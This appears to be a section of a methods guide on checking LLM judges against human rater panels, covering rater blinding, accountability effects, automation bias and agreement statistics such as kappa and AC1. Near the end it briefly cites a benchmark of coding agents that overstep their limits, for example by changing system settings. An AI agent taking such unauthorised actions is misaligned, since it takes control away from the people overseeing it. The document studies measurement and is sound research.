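Raters should not see the grader's score. They also should not know which system wrote the answer, because its reputation can influence them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of LLMs reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) hid both the grader's scores and the models' identities from the people who rated a sample of 170 forecasts along with the models' reasoning.

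Raters can sometimes recognise a system even when its name is removed. Kutsyk and Zieliński hid which method had produced each response, but the first author had presumably read many responses from both methods and might have recognised their style. Raters from outside the project are less likely to recognise it. The order of the answers can also give raters clues. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, each student rated 16 items in a mix of two formats and never saw the same item in both.

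Dobrowolska and colleagues gave their experts the exact prompt that the LLM judge received. This makes the comparison fair because different instructions can't cause a disagreement, but it can't reveal whether the prompt contains the wrong question. Human raters might well have made the same error as the LLM judges that counted reports of a teammate's mistake as hallucinations if they had answered the same faulty question. It is therefore worth asking a few raters the question the developer cares about, in plain words and without the rubric.

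A practice round shows whether raters understand the task. In *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), five raters practised on 20 items from outside the test data, then identified why software that estimates distances from a single photograph had gone wrong. Two of them, who also co-wrote the paper, matched the existing labels on only 50% and 55% of the practice items. Another worked quickly and gave every answer in the main round the same "medium" confidence. The researchers had no rule for excluding raters on these grounds, so they kept all five. Keeping them was better than removing raters afterwards, when it is tempting to drop whoever disagrees with the grader, but setting a rule before the main round would have been better still.

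Low agreement can mean careless raters, unclear instructions or wrong labels, and talking to the raters is the quickest way to find out which. Dobrowolska and colleagues did so after their main round. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. The two experts had an alpha of 0.93 with each other on whether a pathway description named the right input molecules, but only 0.41 and 0.49 with the LLM judge. They disagreed with the judge because they were stricter when a description named the parts of a temporary complex instead of the whole, and the judge was stricter when a description named one protein instead of the protein's family.

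Both causes are questions the instructions could have answered. A pilot would have revealed them in time to revise the wording and collect ratings on fresh items. Answers used in a pilot should stay out of the validation set, since the raters have discussed them. The pilot should also use the same form as the main round, because even asking raters for reasons can change their ratings. Raters trained until they reproduce the developer's labels are no longer an independent check on the developer.

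### Turning several ratings into one

Suppose three people rated each of the 200 answers in the running example. They were unanimous on 134 and split two to one on 66. The grader disagreed with the majority on 12 of the unanimous answers and 20 of the split ones, so its agreement rate was 91% on the first group and 70% on the second. Since there are only two possible labels, one rater agreed with the grader on each of those 20 split answers. A majority vote discards this information and counts all 32 disagreements as grader errors.

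How much disagreement a majority label discards depends on the question. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. They were unanimous on 89.7% of answers when judging whether the answer was grounded in its source documents, but on only 55.8% when judging whether it was correct. A table of majority labels would hide this difference in agreement.

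A mean lets minority ratings affect the result, but it hides how the ratings are distributed. On a five-point scale, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5. Taking the mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend.

Dobrowolska and colleagues used a stricter rule and counted an error only if both experts flagged it. This guards against one expert's false alarm, but it also changes how severe the grader looks. If two experts each flag 30 answers out of 100 and agree on 20, the panel counts 20 errors under the "both" rule and 40 under an "either" rule. A grader that flags 30 would look too strict under the "both" rule and too lenient under the "either" rule.

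In adjudication, another expert or a discussion settles cases where raters disagree. This is useful when some raters missed the right answer, such as a memory leak that only one of three engineers noticed. But the final label no longer shows that the case was hard, and it may reflect seniority or persistence rather than better evidence.

The last option is to keep the full distribution, for example "two passes and one fail". This preserves the disagreement, but only crudely with three raters, because the share of passes can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. A distribution also omits who gave which rating, so the developer can't use it to find a severe rater. The safest course is to store every rating with an anonymous code for the rater, because majorities, means and distributions can all be calculated from that record but can't be used to reconstruct it. *ProactBench* (2026) compares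 its judge with both the majority and each individual rating. On 45 items with at least three ratings, the judge matched the majority exactly on 29.

Raters can discuss their ratings without losing the independent ones if they first work alone and the developer saves those ratings before anyone talks. Discussion lets raters share what they noticed, but they can also talk one another into a mistake, and their ratings afterward no longer count as separate evidence. It is fairer to compare the grader with the independent ratings if it replaces people who worked alone, and with the committee's decision if it replaces a committee.

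### When more than one rating is reasonable

Raters can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Suppose the instructions ask whether an answer is "helpful", and the answer is accurate but useful only to someone who already knows the subject. A rater could reasonably pass it or fail it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to missing context and vague definitions. Even a single rater may find both ratings acceptable.

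Most panels use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one label. Raters can instead mark every label they consider reasonable, producing what Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. The format can change which of two judges ranks higher.

In a hypothetical example, ten raters grade one answer. Three think only "pass" is reasonable, four think only "fail" is, and three would accept either. When told to choose one grade, those last three all pick "fail" because it seems safer. The developer also runs two LLM judges ten times each, both with instructions to choose one grade and with instructions to give every grade they consider reasonable.

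| | Forced choice: pass | Forced choice: fail | Pass is reasonable | Fail is reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge B | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Judge A gives the same mix of response sets as the panel, but picks "pass" when it accepts both labels and has to choose one. Judge B only ever accepts one label. Under forced choice, B matches the panel exactly and A gets the majority label wrong. With response sets, the sum of squared differences from the panel is 0 for A and (0.6 − 0.3)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for B, so A is better by this measure. If the developer's policy is to release any answer that at least half of people find acceptable, this answer qualifies because six out of ten do, and judge A would release it while judge B would block it.

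The forced choices don't reveal the problem, because the panel's count would also be three to seven if all seven had firmly rejected the answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only when the task is "fully specified", meaning that the options cover every combination of reasonable labels. A pass/fail task meets this condition if raters also have a "maybe" option and are told to use it whenever both labels fit.

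They then tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, running eight commercial LLM judges ten times per item under both kinds of instruction. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people were undecided. They expressed this as β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, three of the seven raters who chose "fail" would have accepted "pass", so β is 3/7, or 0.43. The researchers tried values across the range they had measured in the judges, which for the fluency of summaries, for instance, was 0.10 to 0.53.

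On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges under forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at making the same decisions as people. On summary fluency, choosing the judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, both approaches chose the same judge. Across all the tasks, comparing response sets by squared error selected better judges than any forced-choice measure did.

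These results show that forced choice can pick the wrong judge if people are undecided roughly as often as LLMs are. The experiments didn't test whether people are, because nobody collected human response sets. The judges are also old models by now. A developer can check the assumption with little extra work by asking the panel for both forced-choice and response-set ratings on part of the validation set. In the experiments, 100 of these paired ratings were enough to correct the rest of the forced choices almost as well as full information did.

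Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible. Otherwise, they recommend response sets, in which raters mark every label they find reasonable, although this may be more work for raters. If only old forced-choice ratings exist, they suggest comparing the whole distributions of human and judge labels using KL divergence, the sum over labels of *h* log(*h* / *j*), where *h* is the share of people who chose a label and *j* is the share of the judge's runs that did. This measure heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives a label that many people chose.

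Studies with real raters also suggest that the options on the form matter. Kutsyk and Zieliński asked raters whether a model's description of its own behaviour was broad or narrow, and added a third option for responses that didn't describe the behaviour at all. An LLM judge had already accepted every response as describing the behaviour, yet 23% of the ratings used the third option. With only two options, those raters would have had to choose "broad" or "narrow" for a description they thought wasn't there. However, raters can use an extra option inconsistently. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, one rater chose "other / cannot tell" nine times and another never did, so the instructions need to specify when it applies.

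The judging format affects LLM judges too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used LLMs to find faulty items in tests that pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. On one English test, human judges didn't support the official label for 5.5% of pairs, but a panel of LLMs that had to pick the better sentence flagged only 1.7%. Having LLMs rate each sentence separately caught more of the faulty pairs but also produced more false alarms.

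### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Using all of the ratings to improve the grader's prompt leaves none for a fair test. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an LLM judge that scored the quality of software code. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it did so on 51.9% of the full suite of 54.

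The full suite includes the 15 tuning directories, so even the lower figure overstates how well the judge does on directories not used for tuning. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the judge matched the same 12 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting probably explains much of that drop, but not necessarily all of it. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus, while the other 39 were labelled by a model adjusted to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The code and the source of the reference labels therefore changed at the same time, and the data can't separate the two effects. The estimate from the 15 directories is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for 12 out of 15 runs from about 55% to 93%. The 51.9% isn't a clean test result either, because it matches the best of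 six prompt versions that Wahi compared on the same 54 directories.

For other suites, Wahi used a stricter procedure to improve the prompts of AI agents, and it would work equally well for a judge's prompt. The software split the cases once, at the start, into a training set and a held-out set with the same mix of passes and fails. The models that diagnosed failures and rewrote the prompt received only the training set. For the held-out set, the system recorded only the overall pass rate, not which cases failed.

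On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could shift the result by one case. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so Wahi treats their results as warnings of possible problems, not as measurements.

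A developer with 200 rated answers for validation therefore needs other rated answers for tuning. Different answers to the same question should go in the same set, since a prompt adjusted to one of them will probably do well on the others. If the developer reads the 32 disagreements and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the 200 answers become tuning data, and measuring the new prompt's agreement requires new rated answers.

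## How accountability changes what raters say

The same person may rate the same answer differently depending on whether anyone will ask why. An anonymous worker who earns a few cents per answer gains by working quickly and loses little from a mistake that nobody traces. A doctor who expects to explain her ratings to colleagues has a reason to read more carefully, but also to give ratings they will like.

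Psychologists call the doctor's situation accountability. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, describe people as accountable if they expect that an audience may evaluate their decision, ask them to explain it, and reward or punish them for it. The effect comes from expecting the evaluation, even if it never happens. An anonymous worker is accountable if they think the platform will withhold pay for careless ratings. A well-known expert who assumes that nobody will read the forms is hardly accountable, and the trial judges whose verdicts had no effect were closer to this position.

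A panel's accountability can change a grader's agreement rate even though the grader's verdicts stay the same. In the running example, the panel passed 120 of 200 answers. In one variation, raters have to write a reason for each fail but not for a pass, and the majority switches from fail to pass on 16 doubtful answers. In another, raters hear that the company's managers think the chatbot is poor, and the majority switches from pass to fail on 16 doubtful answers. In both variations, the grader had passed 12 of the 16 answers and failed four, so its agreement rate rises by four percentage points in the first and falls by four in the second.

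| Panel's situation | Panel passes | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 120 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Written reasons for fails only | 136 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Managers' low opinion known | 104 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

With the reluctant panel, the grader no longer looks lenient. With the panel that knows the managers' opinion, it looks more lenient than before.

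### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. Which of these happens depends largely on where the bias comes from.

Accountability helps when people err through haste or inattention, because it gives them a reason to slow down and look for flaws in their reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people took evidence against their hypothesis more seriously. Their probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. But effort can't replace missing knowledge. A rater who doesn't know that two drugs interact will pass an answer that recommends both, however long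 she thinks.

Accountability makes a bias worse if the extra effort leads people to use irrelevant information, or if the wrong choice is the easiest one to defend. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to uninformative details, were more easily persuaded by plausible but bad arguments, and stuck more stubbornly to failing investments. A rater who wants something to write in the comments box might mark down a correct answer for a spelling mistake.

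The effect also depends on the audience and the timing. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) tested a model of what people do when they have to justify themselves. If they know the audience's view and haven't committed themselves to a position, they move towards that view because it's the easiest option. If they don't know the audience's view, they anticipate objections from several sides, which makes them more self-critical. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they concentrate on defending it.

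It is best to tell people before they form a judgement that they will have to explain it, but not to tell them what the audience thinks. Hall and colleagues report that Lerner and Tetlock typically found more complex thinking and better judgement under these conditions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock added that people must also respect the audience, and said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

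When a panel discusses its ratings, recording each person's rating beforehand keeps those ratings independent, but it also gives everyone a position to defend. The developer can reduce this problem by telling raters from the start that they will discuss some answers, and by treating a changed rating as normal.

### When raters know what the audience thinks

Supervisors often review managers' ratings of employees, and the managers may know what the supervisor thinks. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for ratings close to the true scores. Half of the women also heard that the supervisor had rated the interviewer poorly.

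Accountability made raters who had heard the supervisor's view more severe. They set a higher bar for a favourable rating than the other groups did, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. The experiment offers less support for the idea that people think harder when they don't know their audience's views, because accountable raters who hadn't heard the supervisor's view didn't show the gains in complex thinking or accuracy that the researcher had expected.

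Accountability can also have opposite effects on raters who answer to different people. In *Do the Right Thing*, employees of advertising agencies privately judged 12 advertisements, then saw market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to justify their predictions. These accountable employees gave the research more weight than their colleagues did if they were account managers or researchers, whose supervisors favoured numbers, but less if they were creative staff, whose department favoured empathy and personal judgement.

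A developer might see the same split on a panel of engineers and customer-service staff if each group expects its own manager to read the ratings. Asking raters how confident they are wouldn't reveal the problem, because accountable employees in the advertising experiment became more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate. Accountability did help them rely more on their own judgement when the research was uninformative.

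Hiding the audience's views is harder when raters have a rubric. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory experiments deliberately keep people unsure what their evaluators regard as good reasoning, whereas real organisations usually have known standards. People there can protect themselves by following accepted practice even where it is inadequate. Raters with a rubric can do the same, because they can defend almost any rating by citing a criterion. If the grader has the same rubric, the panel could agree with it more often simply by following the rubric more closely, without either becoming better at spotting bad answers.

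### Answering for the process or the result

Process accountability requires people to justify how they reached a judgement, whereas outcome accountability considers only the result. On a rating panel, a process check might establish whether the rater opened the source documents and considered every criterion, while an outcome check would compare the rating with a label known to be correct.

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. In an influential one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants judged other people's attitudes. According to Patil and colleagues, the process group expected an interview about how they had made their judgements, while the outcome group could earn a bonus for accuracy. The process group's probabilities were better calibrated, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither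 judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that this group also considered irrelevant information more often. Patil and colleagues add that some of the benefit may come from feeling respected, because an interview, unlike a cash bonus, may suggest to participants that the researchers value their opinions.

The effect of accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. In an elemental task, each cue adds or subtracts its own amount. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another. Marking an essay by adding up points for grammar, structure and evidence is an elemental task, but it becomes configural if good grammar earns no points when the essay is plagiarised.

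Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues argue that people solve elemental tasks by working out how much each cue counts, which process accountability helps them do. In configural tasks they do better by comparing a new case with ones they remember, and process accountability doesn't improve that. Rating a chatbot's answer is often configural, because one dangerous sentence can outweigh everything else. Making raters explain their score on each criterion may therefore help less than it would with a simple checklist.

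Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit even in an elemental task. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from pictures that varied in features such as leg length. In the configural version, with 144 participants, one group had to justify 20 of its 250 practice estimates, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. On new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 for this group and 5.5 for people who had justified nothing. In the elemental version, with 110 participants, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that justification had no effect in either task. Participants were less confident in an estimate they had just justified, but their confidence recovered on later ones.

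These participants already had good reasons to try hard, since they earned money for accuracy and saw the correct value after every practice estimate. An anonymous rater on flat pay has neither, so having to justify ratings could make more difference to that rater. The result suggests that asking for reasons won't add much when people are already motivated and well informed about their mistakes.

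### Ten months of forecasting

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied accountability over a much longer period, ten months. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid of the two. The forecasters could give probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

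All three groups took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting, but their scores were based on different criteria. The outcome group's score depended only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score came from counts of activity, such as how often people forecast each question and how many web links they included in their explanations. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of those explanations. The hybrid group's score gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

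The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts before scoring them. The outcome group was the most accurate at 0.277, followed by the hybrid group at 0.297 and the process group at 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season, although the difference between individual forecasters was small, at about 0.02.

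A separate comparison found a larger gap, with an average score of 0.411 for forecasters who had no accountability and 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these groups were not well matched. The first group had no training, but that probably explains little, since outcome-accountable forecasters in the main experiment did about as well without training (0.269) as with it (0.277). A bigger problem is that the first group never received feedback on their results, so they may have done worse because they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

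The process group's explanations were more persuasive: readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. When readers did change their forecasts, the average gain in accuracy was about the same for both groups. A developer who asks one rater to settle disagreements shouldn't assume that the rater who explains most convincingly is also the most accurate.

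Forecasters find out whether they were right. In this tournament, the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, so they could improve by trial and error. People who rate a chatbot's helpfulness usually get no such feedback. The developer can create some by including answers with a known fault, such as a wrong calculation, but this only shows how well raters catch that kind of fault. For most other answers, holding raters accountable for outcomes can only mean scoring how well they agree with other people.

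### Relying on automated advice

A rater who sees the grader's verdict may adopt it, so panels normally rate without seeing it. Raters may still see a model's judgment if a company, to save time, asks them to correct labels that a model has drafted, or if they work at home and ask a chatbot for its opinion. Accountability might make them check such advice more carefully.

Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a flight simulation in which students had to respond to 100 events. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Although these students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid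 still improved overall performance because it was right most of the time. Similarly, a panel that corrects an automated grader's labels could be more accurate than one that labels from scratch, yet it would miss many of the errors that validation is supposed to find.

Experiments disagree about whether accountability reduces this kind of reliance. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants relied less on a faulty aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared when they were accountable.

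In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Professional training may already have given them a sense of responsibility that students lack. More recently, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reported that reminding people they were responsible for a hiring decision didn't reduce their reliance on an AI tool. Such a reminder may be too weak, because it doesn't mean that anyone will ask for an explanation. Showing people ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help.

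A developer who has to show raters the grader's verdicts can measure how much the raters rely on them by reversing the verdict on a random sample of answers and comparing the panel's ratings with those from raters who saw the original verdicts. If the panel's pass rate on those answers rises from 40% to 65% when the displayed verdict changes from fail to pass, the panel isn't an independent check on the grader.

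### Choosing the conditions for a panel

None of these experiments had people rate the outputs of AI systems. They suggest which biases to look for, but a developer can't assume the effects will be the same size when people rate AI outputs.

Written reasons are most useful when raters know in advance that they must give them for both passes and fails. Asking for reasons only on fails makes a pass the quicker choice. Even when both require reasons, raters may favour faults that are easy to describe, such as a missing citation, over ones that are hard to describe, such as a condescending tone. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which having to justify a decision made people more prone to the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. This could affect a panel that ranks three or more answers at once, but not one that compares two.

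Random audits take less work than asking for a reason every time. The auditor should ask how the rater reached the rating before revealing any opinion of the answer, and auditors should rotate so that raters don't learn one person's preferences. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to help the researchers understand their views with demanding that they defend them. The first wording is less likely to make a rater feel accused of poor work.

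Raters have a reason to game audits that affect their pay. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz manipulated the timing of shipments to produce steady growth because they received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They warn that intelligence analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions. Raters could do the same if they can skip difficult answers, so the developer should assign answers at random and record every skip.

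Paying raters to match the majority is even riskier. Suppose three raters judge an answer that contains a subtle error, and each earns a bonus for voting with the majority. One of them notices the error and thinks that each of the others has a 30% chance of voting fail. If she votes fail, she gets the bonus as long as at least one of the others also votes fail, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If she votes pass, her probability of getting the bonus is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the bonus encourages her to hide the error.

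If everyone who notices the error reasons this way, the panel passes the answer unanimously. The raters then appear highly reliable, and a grader that catches the error is marked wrong. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar herding among fund managers, who may prefer to be wrong together because their employers can't fire all of them. If raters are instead paid for agreeing with a hidden set of expert labels, they don't have to guess what other raters will say, but they have a reason to copy the expert's habits. Using such labels to detect careless work is safer than paying a bonus for every match.

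Raters shouldn't know which system the developer hopes will win, or what management thinks of it. The developer can still tell them who will review their work. For example, it can say that an experienced editor will discuss some of the ratings with the panel, without saying how that editor would rate the answers.

The best rating conditions also depend on whose judgement the grader should predict. If it will replace hospital reviewers who sign their names to each decision, the panel should sign theirs too, even if that makes the raters more cautious. If it is meant to predict what users privately think of an answer, anonymous ratings are more suitable, since users don't have to defend their opinions to anyone.

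A developer can test the effect by randomly assigning raters to two versions of the instructions and comparing how often each group passes the same answers. The number of raters matters more than the number of answers, because with three people in each group, a single severe rater could look like an effect of accountability, however many answers the groups rate. A pilot with 20 people per group rating 30 answers each would be more informative than one with three people per group rating 200 each, though both need 600 ratings per group.

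### Telling an LLM judge that its scores matter

An LLM judge has no salary or reputation to protect, but a developer can still state in the prompt that the score will decide whether a system is released, or that an expert will review the judge's reasons. Experiments on people don't show how such statements would affect a model's verdicts. They might make the judge stricter because the prompt mentions risk, or more lenient because a low score appears to harm someone, or they might have no effect.

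The developer can test the sentence's effect by running the judge on the same answers with and without it. Suppose adding it to the prompt in the running example changes 14 verdicts from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, so the judge passes 118 answers instead of 128. McNemar's test gives (14 − 4)² / 18 = 5.6, which is significant at the 5% level. Random variation between runs would also change some verdicts, but it should change about as many in each direction.

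Any sentence added to the prompt might have changed the verdicts. A third version of the prompt, with a neutral sentence of similar length, helps separate the effect of mentioning consequences from the effect of changing the text. The developer should also try several wordings, because a result from one may not hold for another.

A stricter judge isn't necessarily a better one. Each of the 14 new fails corrects an error if the panel also failed that answer, and adds an error if the panel passed it. The developer should choose between the prompts using answers set aside for tuning, then validate the chosen prompt in the exact wording that will be used.

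## Choosing and computing the agreement measure

The right agreement measure depends on the kind of rating. A pass/fail label either matches the panel's or doesn't. On a five-point scale, a 4 is a smaller mistake than a 1 when the panel gave a 5, so the measure has to account for the size of each error. Pairwise comparisons can end in ties, which the measure has to handle. For a ranking, the measure has to compare the order of the systems instead of individual ratings.

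In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and similar graders. Papers whose graders gave scores on a scale mostly reported correlations, while those with pass/fail labels or pairwise comparisons mostly reported agreement rates, win rates or kappa. The papers handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge in different ways, and hardly any explained their choice.

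### Pass/fail labels

Five well-known coefficients give the same number for pass/fail labels. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores. Kendall's tau-b takes the items two at a time and checks whether both raters put them in the same order. Phi and the Matthews coefficient are other names for Pearson's correlation when there are only two labels. In the running example, all five equal

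φ = (108 × 60 − 12 × 20) / √(120 × 80 × 128 × 72) = 6,240 / 9,406 ≈ 0.66

Spearman's coefficient matches Pearson's because two labels produce only two ranks, and replacing the label values with those ranks doesn't change the correlation. Kendall's tau-b also matches, but it is computed from pairs of answers. The panel and grader order 108 × 60 pairs the same way, each made of one answer that both passed and one that both failed. They order 12 × 20 pairs in opposite ways. The numerator is the difference between these two counts. The panel gives different labels to the two answers in 120 × 80 pairs, and the grader does so in 128 × 72. The denominator is the square root of the product of these two totals.

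Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise reporting at most one of the five, since several identical coefficients look like independent evidence. Their survey doesn't show that this mistake is common, because the papers in it that report several correlations used graded scores, for which the coefficients differ.

Cohen's kappa also reflects differences in pass rate. It equals phi when the grader and the panel pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero when they don't. In the running example the pass rates are 64% and 60%, so kappa (0.661) is almost the same as phi (0.663). If the panel instead passed 100 of 200 answers, and the grader passed those 100 plus 60 of the others, phi would be 0.50 and kappa 0.40. A grader that wrongly failed 60 good answers and made no other mistakes would get the same two values, so neither coefficient shows whether a grader is lenient or strict. That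 requires the four counts, or sensitivity and specificity.

When a rubric has several pass/fail criteria, a developer can average their kappas or pool all the decisions into one table. Rao and Callison-Burch describe one criterion that 80% of answers meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and another that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average is 0.55. They estimate the pooled kappa at about 0.85 (it comes to 0.89 if the grader and the panel pass the same share of answers on each criterion). The pooled figure is higher partly because the grader gets credit for matching the difference in pass rates between the two criteria. A developer should report the criteria separately, and calculate margins of error by resampling whole answers, because misreading one answer can cause errors on several criteria.

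### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose the panel now rates 400 answers from a better chatbot and passes 380 of them, or 95%. The grader still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, so it passes 342 of the 380 good answers and 5 of the 20 bad ones. Agreement rises to 357 / 400 = 0.89. But chance agreement also rises, to 0.95 × 0.8675 + 0.05 × 0.1325 = 0.831, because the grader passes 347 / 400 = 0.8675 of the answers. Kappa therefore falls from 0.66 to 0.36. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect, often called the kappa paradox, in 1990.

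Krippendorff's alpha behaves the same way. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

With two possible labels, D_o is the share of answers on which the raters differ. D_e is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the raters' combined labels differ. If *q* is the two raters' average pass rate, D_e is about 2*q*(1 − *q*). Alpha can be calculated when some ratings are missing, but it doesn't distinguish the grader from the panel or show who was more lenient. With several raters and two possible labels, it is practically the same as Fleiss' kappa, another extension of kappa to more than two raters. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a difference of 0.001 between the two measures for 100 items and three raters.

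Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that they rarely guess when nearly all the labels are the same. For two labels, its chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of ratings that use one of the labels. This is almost exactly the value alpha uses for chance disagreement. PABAK is simpler because it always sets chance agreement at 0.5, so it equals twice the agreement rate minus one.

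| | 60% pass | 95% pass | 95% pass, grader passes everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Agreement rate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the paradox. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but not kappa, because nearly all the labels in its validation sets are the same. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests LLM judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa rather than another common measure, on the grounds that it handles imbalanced labels well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree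 Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement.

The grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so the fall in kappa from 0.66 to 0.36 doesn't mean that it has become worse at judging good or bad answers. For the same reason, kappas from sets with different pass rates are not a sound basis for ranking two graders.

But the fall is useful information for anyone who acts on the grader's fails. The panel agreed with 60 of the grader's 72 fails (83%) in the original set, but only 15 of 53 (28%) in the new set. AC1 rises over the same change and is highest for a grader that never fails anything, so it is a poor choice for validating a grader meant to find rare faults.

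*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, for example by changing system settings. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the negative values to the paradox, since a few disagreements on rare cases are enough to push kappa below zero. However, the judge is there to catch those few cases. If a person and a judge each flag two out of 200 cases, with no overlap, they agree on 98% of cases and have a kappa of −0.01. AC1 would be 0.98, even though the judge missed both violations the person found.

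A kappa near zero can also mean that the labels vary too little to measure agreement beyond chance. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 for some tasks because one of the two annotators gave every item the same label. Whichever coefficient is used, such data can't show whether that annotator would recognise an exception, meaning an item that deserves a different label. Even with some exceptions, the estimate is imprecise. The running example's kappa of 0.66 has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.77. A set of the same size with only ten fails would give a kappa of about 0.36, with an interval of about 0.16 to 0.57. Collecting more failing answers helps more than switching to a coefficient that gives a higher value.

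### Scores on an ordered scale

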